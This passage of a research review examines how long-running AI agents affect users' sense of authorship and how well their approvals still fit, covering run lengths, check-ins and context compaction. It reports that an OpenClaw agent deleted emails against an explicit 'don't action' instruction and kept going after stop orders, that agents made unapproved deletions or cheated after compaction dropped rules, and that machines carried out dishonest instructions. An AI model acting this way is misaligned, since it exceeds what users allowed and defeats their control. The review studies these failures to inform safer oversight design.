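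Several steps therefore don't remove binding, at least in short laboratory sequences that people carry out themselves. This makes it somewhat more likely that the other actor, rather than the intermediate events, explains the missing binding in Pfister's chain. The tasks and measures differed, though, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

Muth also found that explicitly knowing that they had caused the sequence did not make people feel more in control or claim more authorship. A user who knows that an agent acted on their approval may therefore not feel like the author of the result. The thesis opens with a coffee machine on which Muth chose the milk and sugar in advance. The coffee sometimes came out sweet although Muth never takes sugar. It was unclear whether Muth had pressed the wrong button or the machine had made an error, so Muth had reason to blame the machine despite being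 the only person involved.

### Separating the wait from the handover

A longer agent run usually contains more steps and more choices that the user did not make, as well as a longer wait. A study that only compares short and long runs can't tell which of these weakened felt authorship. Suppose that a person's rating falls by b points for each hour of waiting and by c points for each choice the agent makes on its own, and that the agent makes k choices an hour. After a run of t hours:

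rating = starting rating − (b + c × k) × t

If an agent makes choices at a steady rate, a study that varies only how long it runs can estimate only the combined effect of the waiting and the choices. Suppose ratings of felt authorship fell by 6 points an hour and the agent made three choices an hour. The whole loss could come from waiting, at 6 points an hour, from the choices, at 2 points each, or from some of both. A faster agent might restore felt authorship if waiting were to blame, but a more detailed plan would help more if the choices were.

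A factorial design, in which every level of one factor meets every level of the other, could separate them. Berberian and colleagues' experiment is the closest existing model, although its delays lasted only a few seconds. A version for long-running agents could have three ways of changing the prices in a shop:

- The person enters the new prices, and a simple timer applies them.
- The person writes a list of exact prices, and an agent applies it.
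- The person states a goal, and an agent chooses the prices and applies them.

An experiment could separate the effects of handing the task over and waiting. Either a timer or an AI agent would carry out the approved task, one minute or five hours after approval. The five-hour timer would add a long wait without another decision-maker, and the one-minute agent would add a decision-maker without a long wait. The extra delay would have to be idle time, so that the number of steps stayed the same. All participants would see the same result, hear about it as soon as it happened, and rate on the same scale how much they had caused it.

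These invented ratings show how researchers would read the results:

| Who sets and applies the prices | After one minute | After five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Person, with a timer | 90 | 80 |
| Agent, from the person's exact list | 80 | 70 |
| Agent, choosing prices to meet a goal | 50 | 25 |

The largest loss is 65 points, from 90 to 25. Waiting alone accounts for 10 points, the fall from 90 to 80 with a timer. Handing the task over accounts for 40 points, the fall from 90 to 50 at one minute, of which 10 come from having an agent apply the prices and 30 from letting it choose them. The remaining 15 points are an interaction, which appears only when the agent chooses and the wait is long. A study that compared only someone who changes a price directly with someone who approves an overnight run could measure the 65-point loss but couldn't separate the effects of handing over and waiting.

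Interactions take many participants to detect. With a different group of people in each condition, and ratings that typically vary by 25 points from person to person, the number needed per group is roughly:

n = 4 × (2.8 × 25 / 15)² ≈ 88

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction at the usual 5% significance threshold. Six groups would then need about 530 people. The study would need fewer if each person went through several conditions on different days, but participants might then learn what to expect from the agent.

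### Honesty when a machine does the reporting

Delegation also changes what people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls when they had an incentive to misreport them. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave the machine explicit rules, trained it on examples (supervised learning), or set it a general goal. The researchers predicted that people would cheat more when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it, because they could more plausibly deny having intended it.

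The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports very similar results in its first two studies. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they gave the machine rules, about 50% when they trained it and fewer than one in five when they set it a goal. The share of honest people was therefore about 20 percentage points lower with explicit rules than with reporting in person, and roughly another 25 points lower with training. These effects held whether people had to delegate or chose to.

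The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says in its summary that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A vague request to a machine can therefore remove both the person's reluctance to ask for something dishonest and a human assistant's reluctance to do it.

Delegation affected behavior less consistently in Caspar and colleagues' experiments. In the first, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders (an average of 31.6 out of 60) than when they pressed the key themselves (29.2). In the second, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3 compared with 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest this was because victims in the second experiment couldn't tell whether the commander or the executor had made the choice, so executors could let the commander take the blame.

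Neither shock counts nor honesty rates measure felt authorship. People may cheat through a machine because they feel less like the author of the lie, or because they expect others to blame them less. Köbis and colleagues varied how people instructed the machine, but not how long they waited for it. Reporting in person, giving rules and setting a goal roughly match the three rows of the proposed design at a short delay, so the results don't show whether people would ask for more dishonesty from a machine that acted five hours later.

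## How long do agents run unattended, and does the approval still fit when they act?

Most measured agent runs are short. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, although one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Some people leave agents working for hours or overnight, but there are no good figures on how many. An approval can stop fitting during a run because circumstances change, because the agent makes choices the person never considered, or because the agent loses an instruction. No published experiment appears to have tested whether longer runs weaken users' sense of authorship over the result.

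### Run lengths in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, drawing on millions of interactions between people and agents. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Length of a turn | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Median | late 2025 to early 2026 | about 45 seconds |
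| 99.9th percentile | late September 2025 | under 25 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | early January 2026 | over 45 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile | February 2026 | about 42 minutes |

One turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so someone who starts 50 turns a day would have one that long about every 20 days.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the rise. They got shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

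The figures cover only interactive sessions in one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, so they probably miss many jobs that run with nobody at the keyboard. Turn length also doesn't measure the delay the user experiences. If an agent stops after five minutes to ask a question while its user is asleep, the turn lasts five minutes, but the user may not see the question for eight hours.

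Even the median turn is 180 times as long as the quarter-second delay in the standard laboratory task. It also exceeds the 30-second limit that Wegner and Wheatley suggested for priority, so an ordinary turn may outlast the thought that started it, unless the person watches and keeps the task in mind.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 turned it on in more than 40%. When a person approves each command, the delay between approval and action stays short however long the run lasts. With automatic approval, the person's last voluntary act is the original request, so an action 45 minutes into a turn comes 45 minutes after that request.

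Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

People are less involved when agents work on complex tasks. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled actions this way when no human was involved.

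### Time horizon and running time

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. Anthropic cites a time horizon of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn lengths was about 42 minutes.

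The time horizon measures how difficult a task is and the turn length measures elapsed time, so the two figures don't conflict. An agent might take 20 minutes to finish a programming task that would take a person five hours. Another might need all night for a task that would take ten minutes of a person's attention, because it has to wait for a slow test. METR also tests models without people interrupting them, whereas Claude Code often stops to ask its user a question.

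With a longer time horizon, a single approval can cover more work, and so more choices that the agent makes for the person. The person doesn't necessarily wait longer, since Anthropic points out that more capable models may do the same work faster and that several agents working at once also shorten a turn. As models improve, people might hand over more work and wait less for it.

### Agents left running for hours

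Reports of much longer runs come mainly from enthusiasts and journalists. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who claimed that his agent did eight hours of work while he slept. Other early users told Goldman that they had to check logs and review results constantly. She also describes an investor's account of a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. In these anecdotes, some people run agents overnight, and others who try keep checking on them.

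Researchers also test agents on long runs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used programming and research tasks with time limits of 6 or 10 hours and no user involved. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is total use, which could be a few long runs or many short ones.

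Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

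*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed experienced developers as they worked on their own coding tasks with their usual agents, thought aloud and drew diagrams of how they supervised. The 90-minute sessions could show how people supervise agents while present, but not what happens after they leave.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how independently they said they let agents work, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for about 2%. The typical run length in one group of users may therefore be a poor guide to how another group works.

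### Changed circumstances and unforeseen choices

If one of the shop owner's suppliers raises its prices at 20:00, the agent still makes the approved price change at 21:30, even though the owner would no longer approve it, and the shop sells at a loss.

Suppose the facts a plan depends on change at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance of at least one change before the agent acts is about 0.06% after 45 seconds, 4% after 45 minutes and 16% after three and a half hours. An approval can therefore go out of date while the agent works, whether or not the delay affects how the owner feels.

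People also change their minds. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 5% came from users who wanted to change the requirements in the middle of a task. They could do so because they were present, whereas an owner who thinks of a better price at midnight, after the agent has acted on the old one, is too late to change it.

Even if nothing changes, a plan leaves many choices open. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In these cases the user got to decide. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed also described choices that agents had made without them. Of these developers, 54% had stepped in because the agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for.

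Small departures add up over a long run. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of its steps right "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. By the same arithmetic, if an agent makes 20 choices that each have a 95% chance of matching what the user would have chosen, there is a 64% chance that at least one doesn't match. Agents can catch some of their own errors by running tests, but tests rarely show that the user would have preferred something else.

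On Wegner and Wheatley's account, such choices weaken consistency because the result contains things the person never thought of. An approval can lack consistency from the start if the person didn't read what they approved. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. About 64% often approved at least one type this way.

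Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to report approving actions with less scrutiny. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so they can't show how often anyone approved an action without reading it. Still, they make it risky to treat a recorded approval as evidence that the person had the action in mind.

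### Instructions lost when the context is condensed

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills the window, the software around the model usually has the model summarize the work so far, replaces the earlier text with the summary and continues. Engineers call this context compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction no longer affects what the agent does unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

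Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions that had been compacted at least once. They used language models to extract 269 instructions that users had given before compaction and to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions overall, but the losses were uneven.

| Type of instruction | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
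| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "ask me before you change the database" may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help them continue the task, which doesn't require the user's restrictions.

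Longer runs can lose more instructions, because they fill the context window more often and the agent's history is summarized each time. In one test, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9. Models differed widely: Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the lost rules didn't cause the cheating.

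Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of users' restrictions on average. They used mostly smaller models and inserted a single restriction into about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of other conversations and research. Salle and colleagues counted every kind of instruction in real sessions, including descriptions of what to build, which summaries usually keep. The rate for a given user probably depends on the model, the summarizing prompt and how often the instruction comes up.

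### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that she had lost control of an agent that was deleting her emails. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 18:00 and ordered it to stop three times over the next three minutes. She couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer.

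Yue blamed compaction. The method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Wang and colleagues tested whether this could happen by asking an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions under the same condition, letting compaction occur, and then sending a message such as "continue" that didn't authorize any deletion.

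| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction, restriction missing from summary | 28 of 75 |
| After compaction, restriction kept in summary | 2 of 25 |

The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message, so they aren't 100 independent trials. Still, the difference between 37% and 8% is strong evidence that a lost instruction can lead to unwanted deletions.

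It isn't certain that Yue's agent lost an instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that instructions telling the agent to be proactive might have been responsible. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop three more times.

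Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records a reported attempt to delete emails. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, 2026). Yue's own evidence suggests that compaction probably contributed, but nobody appears to have established the full cause.

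Yue approved a review and explicitly withheld approval for anything more, so she never approved the deletions. Once that restriction was gone, the remaining text could be read as permission. She still called the episode a "rookie mistake", accepting some blame for an outcome she had tried to prevent. This is one person's judgment after the event, so it suggests only that people can hold themselves responsible for an agent's act that they didn't want.

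Yue noticed the problem within minutes, but noticing can take much longer. OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later, and told the government on September 10. These dates show how long an outcome can go unnoticed, but not whether any user had approved the task.

### Delegation regret

An approval can also fail to fit when there is hardly any delay. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students at one American university completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw in a supervised session of about 45 minutes. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky aspect.

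| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The task the students gave the agent included sending an email, and the agent sent it without showing it to them first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest aspect of the task, although most rated the email adequate or good. One student acknowledged having asked OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

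Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is people's unhappiness that the agent did more than they would have authorized, rather than that it made an error. They argue that the students objected because the email couldn't be undone and reached another person. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the students could verify the result before using it. Planning produced milder regret, with 8 of the 20 surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it.

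All 20 participants named the missing confirmation. If they had been a random sample of similar students, the true share who would name it would very probably be above 80%. But they were volunteers from one department who were new to such agents, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so its quality may have caused some of the discomfort. Naming a risk when asked for one also doesn't show that participants regretted what happened.

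The study also measured authorization rather than authorship. None of the seven ratings measured whether the students felt that they had sent the email, and the agent acted while they sat in front of it. The study does show that people who approve a whole task may not feel that they have approved its last step, even when they asked for that step and nothing has changed since, so a long wait can't be the only reason an approval stops fitting.

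### Running time and felt authorship

No published experiment appears to have varied how long an AI agent runs, or waits before acting, and measured whether users felt they had caused the outcome, owned it or were responsible for it. The closest experiments, by Didion and colleagues and by Berberian and colleagues, used delays of at most 2.25 seconds, a twentieth of the median Claude Code turn.

Studies of real users have the same gap. Anthropic measured how long agents ran but didn't ask users how they felt about the results. Even if it had asked and found lower ratings for longer turns, the length might not have been the cause, because people choose which tasks to let run, and experienced users choose differently from new ones.

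Wu and colleagues did ask developers about their feelings, but about agents in general rather than particular runs. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction with their work (a correlation of 0.34). They also more often doubted their own way of working when they saw how productive others were with agents. Monitoring a background run may therefore make work less satisfying, although the survey can't show whether the strain or the dissatisfaction came first. People can also be dissatisfied with work they fully regard as their own.

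## Do check-ins during a run restore the link?

Check-ins can probably restore part of the link between a person and what an agent does, and asking the person for a real decision looks more promising than only informing them. The evidence is indirect. Most experiments with AI agents measured trust, workload, perceived speed or task success, and the few that measured the sense of agency used flying, driving or steering tasks. Waits in this research lasted seconds or minutes, so applying the results to runs of several hours is an extrapolation.

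### Which delays a check-in can shorten

A progress message covers work the agent has already done, so it can shorten the outcome-to-notice delay only for outcomes that have already happened. In the shop example, a progress message at 21:25 would leave that delay at nine hours, because no customer would have ordered at the wrong price yet. The message's most likely effect is on the judgment of agency, since someone who follows a run has fewer other possible causes to consider when the result comes in.

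A preview announces the agent's next act, which goes ahead unless the person stops it. The preview brings the plan back to mind before the act, as Wegner and Wheatley's priority condition requires, and gives the person a prediction that the act can match. It might therefore raise both the feeling and the judgment of agency, though it shortens none of the three delays.

When the agent asks for a decision, it waits for the owner's answer, which is a voluntary act and a new approval. If the owner replies at 21:25 and the agent changes the prices at 21:30, the delay between approval and action falls from three and a half hours to five minutes. The time between the owner's last act and learning of the orders at 08:00 falls by a much smaller proportion, from 14 hours to 10 hours and 35 minutes.

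### Progress messages

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress messages on 45 people from an automotive company. Participants sat in a mock-up of a car and read requests aloud to a voice assistant, such as to drive to a contact's address and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One type of request took the assistant three steps and 26 seconds, and the other took six steps and 45 seconds. In half of the trials, the assistant acknowledged the request, stayed silent and then gave a full answer. In the other half, it gave an update every five seconds, by voice and on a screen, and a shorter answer at the end. Both versions took the same total time.

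| Measure | Scale | Average change with updates | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1 to 7 | +1.2 | 1.01 |
| Dependability | −3 to +3 | +0.4 | 0.47 |
| Trust | 1 to 7 | +0.3 | 0.38 |
| Task load | 0 to 100 | −4.4 | −0.26 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The updates therefore made the assistant seem much faster, although it was not, and changed the other ratings modestly. They also reduced the effect of a longer wait on ratings of speed, which fell from 4.10 to 3.62 between the shorter and the longer task when the assistant was silent, but only from 5.19 to 4.97 when it gave updates.

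Kirmayr and colleagues did not measure agency. The dependability scale comes closest, because it covers how controllable and predictable the assistant seemed. But a passenger can find a taxi driver predictable and responsive without feeling that they drove the car. Participants also read out requests that the researchers had written, so they had little authorship to lose or regain. It's unknown whether a wait that only seems shorter affects felt authorship in the way a shorter wait does, because experimenters in the laboratory work on delay and ratings changed the actual delay.

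The experiment also had no condition with only a signal such as "working on it", so it can't show whether the content of the updates mattered. Kirmayr and colleagues think it did, partly because earlier research found that people trusted a system more when it explained a delay than when it only announced one.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for developers who run several coding agents at once. Participants became better at noticing when they should step in, but their perceived control and the success of their interventions did not reliably improve. Nine participants reported no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' output, four found it easier with the new interface, and three found it easier with the ordinary one. One participant compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who thinks about goals and the roadmap and has less detailed knowledge to draw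 on when an agent gets into trouble. People may therefore get better information about a run while becoming more distant from the work.

*Sidekick* (2026) compared ways for computer-use agents to keep a multitasking user informed. Participants rated the richest feedback better for intervening in time and regaining context, without extra workload, but their trust and confidence were similar in all conditions. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), developers who could see a graph of their project and the agent's activity trusted the assistant slightly less than those who had only a chat window (median 17 versus 18 on a scale from 4 to 20) and reported more mental demand.

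Trust can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when people see more of a run, but it doesn't measure felt authorship. Someone can trust a courier completely without feeling that they delivered the parcel, and an owner who distrusts the agent and rewrites every price may feel strongly that the result is their own. Trust doesn't reliably indicate good work either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data analysis with an agent. Those who trusted it more felt more confident, engaged and satisfied, but raters did not judge their work to be better.

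### Previews of the next act

Research on automation has tested previews more directly than research on AI agents has. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people supervised an aircraft system. The experiments tested whether messages about what the system was about to do would make people accept it more and give them more control. The messages improved both acceptance and performance.

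Acceptance differs from felt authorship, since a pilot may accept an autopilot's turn without feeling that they made it. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* proposes that explanations raise the sense of agency, which makes people more willing to accept the system. Le Goff and colleagues' results fit this proposal, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that a warning makes the supervisor's job easier and people like systems that do this.

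*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions (2022)* measured agency itself. Participants steered around obstacles with a system's help. The experiment varied whether they could choose the direction and whether the system displayed its confidence in the direction to take. When the system displayed its confidence, participants had a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in their decisions and performed better. The paper lists temporal binding among its keywords, so some of its evidence on agency may share the weaknesses of that measure.

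Less expectedly, participants also had a stronger sense of agency when the decision was taken away from them, which the researchers linked to the lighter mental load. This conflicts with Berberian and colleagues' finding that ratings fell with every step the computer took over. Success may explain part of the difference. The review describes a game by Wen and colleagues in which a computer ignored players' wrong commands. When delayed responses made the game very hard, players felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Wen and colleagues also found that drivers kept a strong sense of agency when an automated co-driver shared their intention and drove well. If good results strengthen felt authorship, a check-in might help simply by preventing a bad result.

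*Aligning Minds and Machines* (Houdoyer, 2026), a doctoral thesis focused on autonomous driving, found that automation and opaque AI can reduce the sense of agency and that explaining what the system intends can partly restore it. Together with the steering study, it reasonably supports the idea that previews raise the sense of agency when the act follows promptly. The size of the gain is uncertain, and a driver is already attending to the task, while the owner of a long-running agent may be doing something else.

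The timing of a preview may matter a great deal. In Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, a word heard 30 seconds before the cursor stopped was too early to raise people's ratings of their own intention. A preview five minutes ahead would also be too early by that standard, unless the owner kept thinking about the prices. It would still give the owner time to object, which a preview one second ahead would not. Designers may therefore have to choose between a preview that feels connected to the act and one that gives the person a chance to stop it.

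Showing people a preview of an action they cannot stop raises an ethical problem. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* points out that the control people feel over a system can be an illusion, and that the benefit of keeping them engaged has to be weighed against the ethics of creating that illusion. An owner who is notified at 21:29 of a price change due at 21:30, and cannot reach the computer in time, might feel more involved in the change and accept more blame for it without having had any more say.

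### Requests for a decision

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested involving people in an agent's planning and in its execution. Their 248 online participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and setting alarms. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo planned each task and carried out the plan in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Independently of that, about half saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action.

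| Tasks completed correctly | No involvement | Approving each action | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. The two tasks in the table show why this average can mislead. The plan for the alarms was already correct, so editing it could only make it worse or leave it no better. The plan for the trip was also correct, but while carrying it out the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw that choice before it took effect could replace it. Their success rate nearly quadrupled, although more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

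He and colleagues measured trust, confidence, perceived risk, workload and task success, but not agency. Involving people in both stages raised their workload, and involvement lowered their confidence in their decisions. The model is also old by 2026 standards, and newer agents should make fewer such errors, so the finding about where to involve people probably holds better than the percentages.

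A person's own choice may also be easier to remember. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* cites Hon and Yeo (2021), who found that people remembered stimuli better when they felt agency over them. If the same holds for business decisions, an owner who chose a price at 21:25 would remember that choice better the next morning than a plan they had only accepted. This would help their judgment of agency, which depends on memory after such a delay.

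Some interfaces let people and agents share decisions throughout a task. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an open-source system, a person first edits the plan with the agent, can take over its browser at any time, and has to approve high-stakes actions. In its example, an employee booking a shuttle corrects the booking link and pick-up spot in the plan, then interrupts the agent to select a different seat. The agent calls the employee back to enter payment details and approve the booking. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) is a similar system for scientists that shows the plan, the division of roles and the progress so far in a shared document. A scientist returning to it can see the original plan beside what the agent has done with it. These designs let people make real decisions, but the chance to step in doesn't establish that people feel the result is their own.

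In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built Sidecar, a side chat that listed decisions the main agent had made without asking and suggested directions to explore. Sixteen people made a web application and a video, with and without it. With Sidecar, they felt more involved in what the agent was doing and felt that they made more progress while waiting. They also noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. Feeling involved in a process is closer to felt authorship than trust is, though it is not quite the same as feeling that one caused the result.

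Sidecar also increased mental workload. Participants welcomed the extra thinking about the task itself, but found it tiring to interpret suggestions and relate them to the main conversation, especially when the suggestions were several steps ahead of the agent.

### Interruptions and the cost of returning

Interruption researchers treat the resumption lag, the time people need to get back into a task they have left, as the main burden of an interruption. Pu and colleagues argue that agents add another burden, because a person who turns to other work also has to keep track of an agent that may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment.

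In interviews with 12 people who use agents daily, ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and many found this a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, where they sometimes stayed longer than they had meant to. One of them missed the end of runs "all the time" despite watching for it. The participants wanted support that they could start themselves and easily ignore, and they didn't want a system to fill every wait.

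When the agent asks for a decision, the shop owner has to switch tasks twice. At 21:25 they have to recall a plan from 18:00 well enough to answer, and then they have to return to what they were doing. Including the original instruction in the message would make the first switch easier. The second depends partly on timing. Earlier research that Pu and colleagues cite found that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breaks in a person's activity, but an agent that can't see when its user pauses will often miss those breaks.

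Each question can also hold up the run. If the owner is asleep when the agent asks, the agent may wait until morning, so a check-in meant to shorten the delay between approval and action could add ten hours to it.

### Approval without reading

Asking a person for a decision during a run helps only if they make the decision themselves, and many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often approved some kinds of agent action without close review.

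Reading isn't always enough either. In three of He and colleagues' tasks, the agent's plan contained a flaw. Between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit the plan, depending on the task and group, still trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues think the plans looked plausible enough to mislead people. These participants were generally willing to intervene. Of the 124 who reviewed each action, 114 changed at least one, and together they specified their own action 445 times.

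Prompts can also make people look attentive when they aren't. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes a driving study by Victor and colleagues in which reminders got drivers of a partly automated car to hold the wheel and look at the road. The drivers still didn't engage with the driving and failed to prevent a crash with an object in their path. An owner who taps "approve" forty times in an evening may be similarly disengaged.

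An invented example shows the possible downsides of frequent prompts. Suppose a run has 40 routine steps and one where the agent is about to make a wrong choice. If the agent asks about all 41, the owner reads one prompt in five. If it asks only once, the owner reads the prompt nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the owner catches the error whenever they read the prompt for that step, and that each prompt takes two minutes, including the return to what they were doing.

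| Design | Chance of catching the error | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt at every step | 20% | 82 minutes |
| One prompt, always at the right step | 90% | 2 minutes |
| One prompt, at the right step a quarter of the time | 22.5% | 2 minutes |

Under these assumptions, a single prompt does slightly better than 41, even if the agent recognizes the critical step only one time in four. That wouldn't hold if the owner read every prompt, or if the step could cause serious, irreversible harm. For a step like that, software should require approval regardless of the agent's risk estimate.

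### Asking rarely, about choices that matter

The evidence favors a few check-ins at points where the person's answer would change what happens. Approving each action helped He and colleagues' participants most where the agent had a real choice to make. Pochampally and colleagues found that students' desire to approve the agent's actions exceeded their trust in it only in the email task. Drivers interviewed by Kirmayr and colleagues wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be serious, as with emails and contacts, but were willing to let it choose between two fast-food restaurants on its own.

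Check-ins that ask the person to choose should also strengthen felt authorship more than check-ins that only inform them. In research on delegation, people claimed more responsibility when they had decided exactly what should happen. A check-in that offers real alternatives lets the person make that kind of decision again, shortly before the agent acts, while "Shall I continue?" leaves them little to decide.

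A check-in should also repeat the original instruction, preferably in the person's own words, so they can compare what they wanted with what the agent is about to do. This may also protect against the loss of instructions when software condenses the agent's context, but only if the software stores the instruction separately and copies it into the message. If the agent wrote the reminder from its own summary, any restriction missing from the summary would be missing from the reminder too. For the same reason, it would be safer to have a rule in the surrounding software trigger check-ins than to rely on the agent to remember them.

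How often an agent asks should probably change with the user's experience. The people Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed wanted detailed updates at first, fewer once the assistant had proved reliable, and detailed ones again for unfamiliar tasks. Experienced Claude Code users already behave somewhat like this, approving fewer actions one by one.

The effect of these recommendations on felt authorship is only inferred. Nobody appears to have compared progress messages, previews and decision requests in one experiment on whether people feel that they caused the result, let alone with hours between approval and outcome. Nobody has tested whether repeating the instruction helps, or whether asking fewer questions makes each answer feel more like a person's own decision.

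### The shop at 21:25

Suppose again that a supplier raised its price at 20:00, this time for one product, so that the approved price was below cost. At 21:25 the agent sends the owner one message that repeats the instruction to match competitors' prices, explains that doing so would lose money on this product because of the supplier's increase, and offers three options: use the approved price, set a price just above cost, or keep the old price.

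If the owner picks a price just above cost, the wrong orders never happen, and the orders at 23:00 come in at a price the owner chose 95 minutes earlier with the reason in view. The owner will still learn of the actual orders only at 08:00, but can then connect the result with a recent decision of their own. That decision should be easier to remember than the 18:00 approval and closer in content to what happened, and fewer other causes will have had time to intervene.

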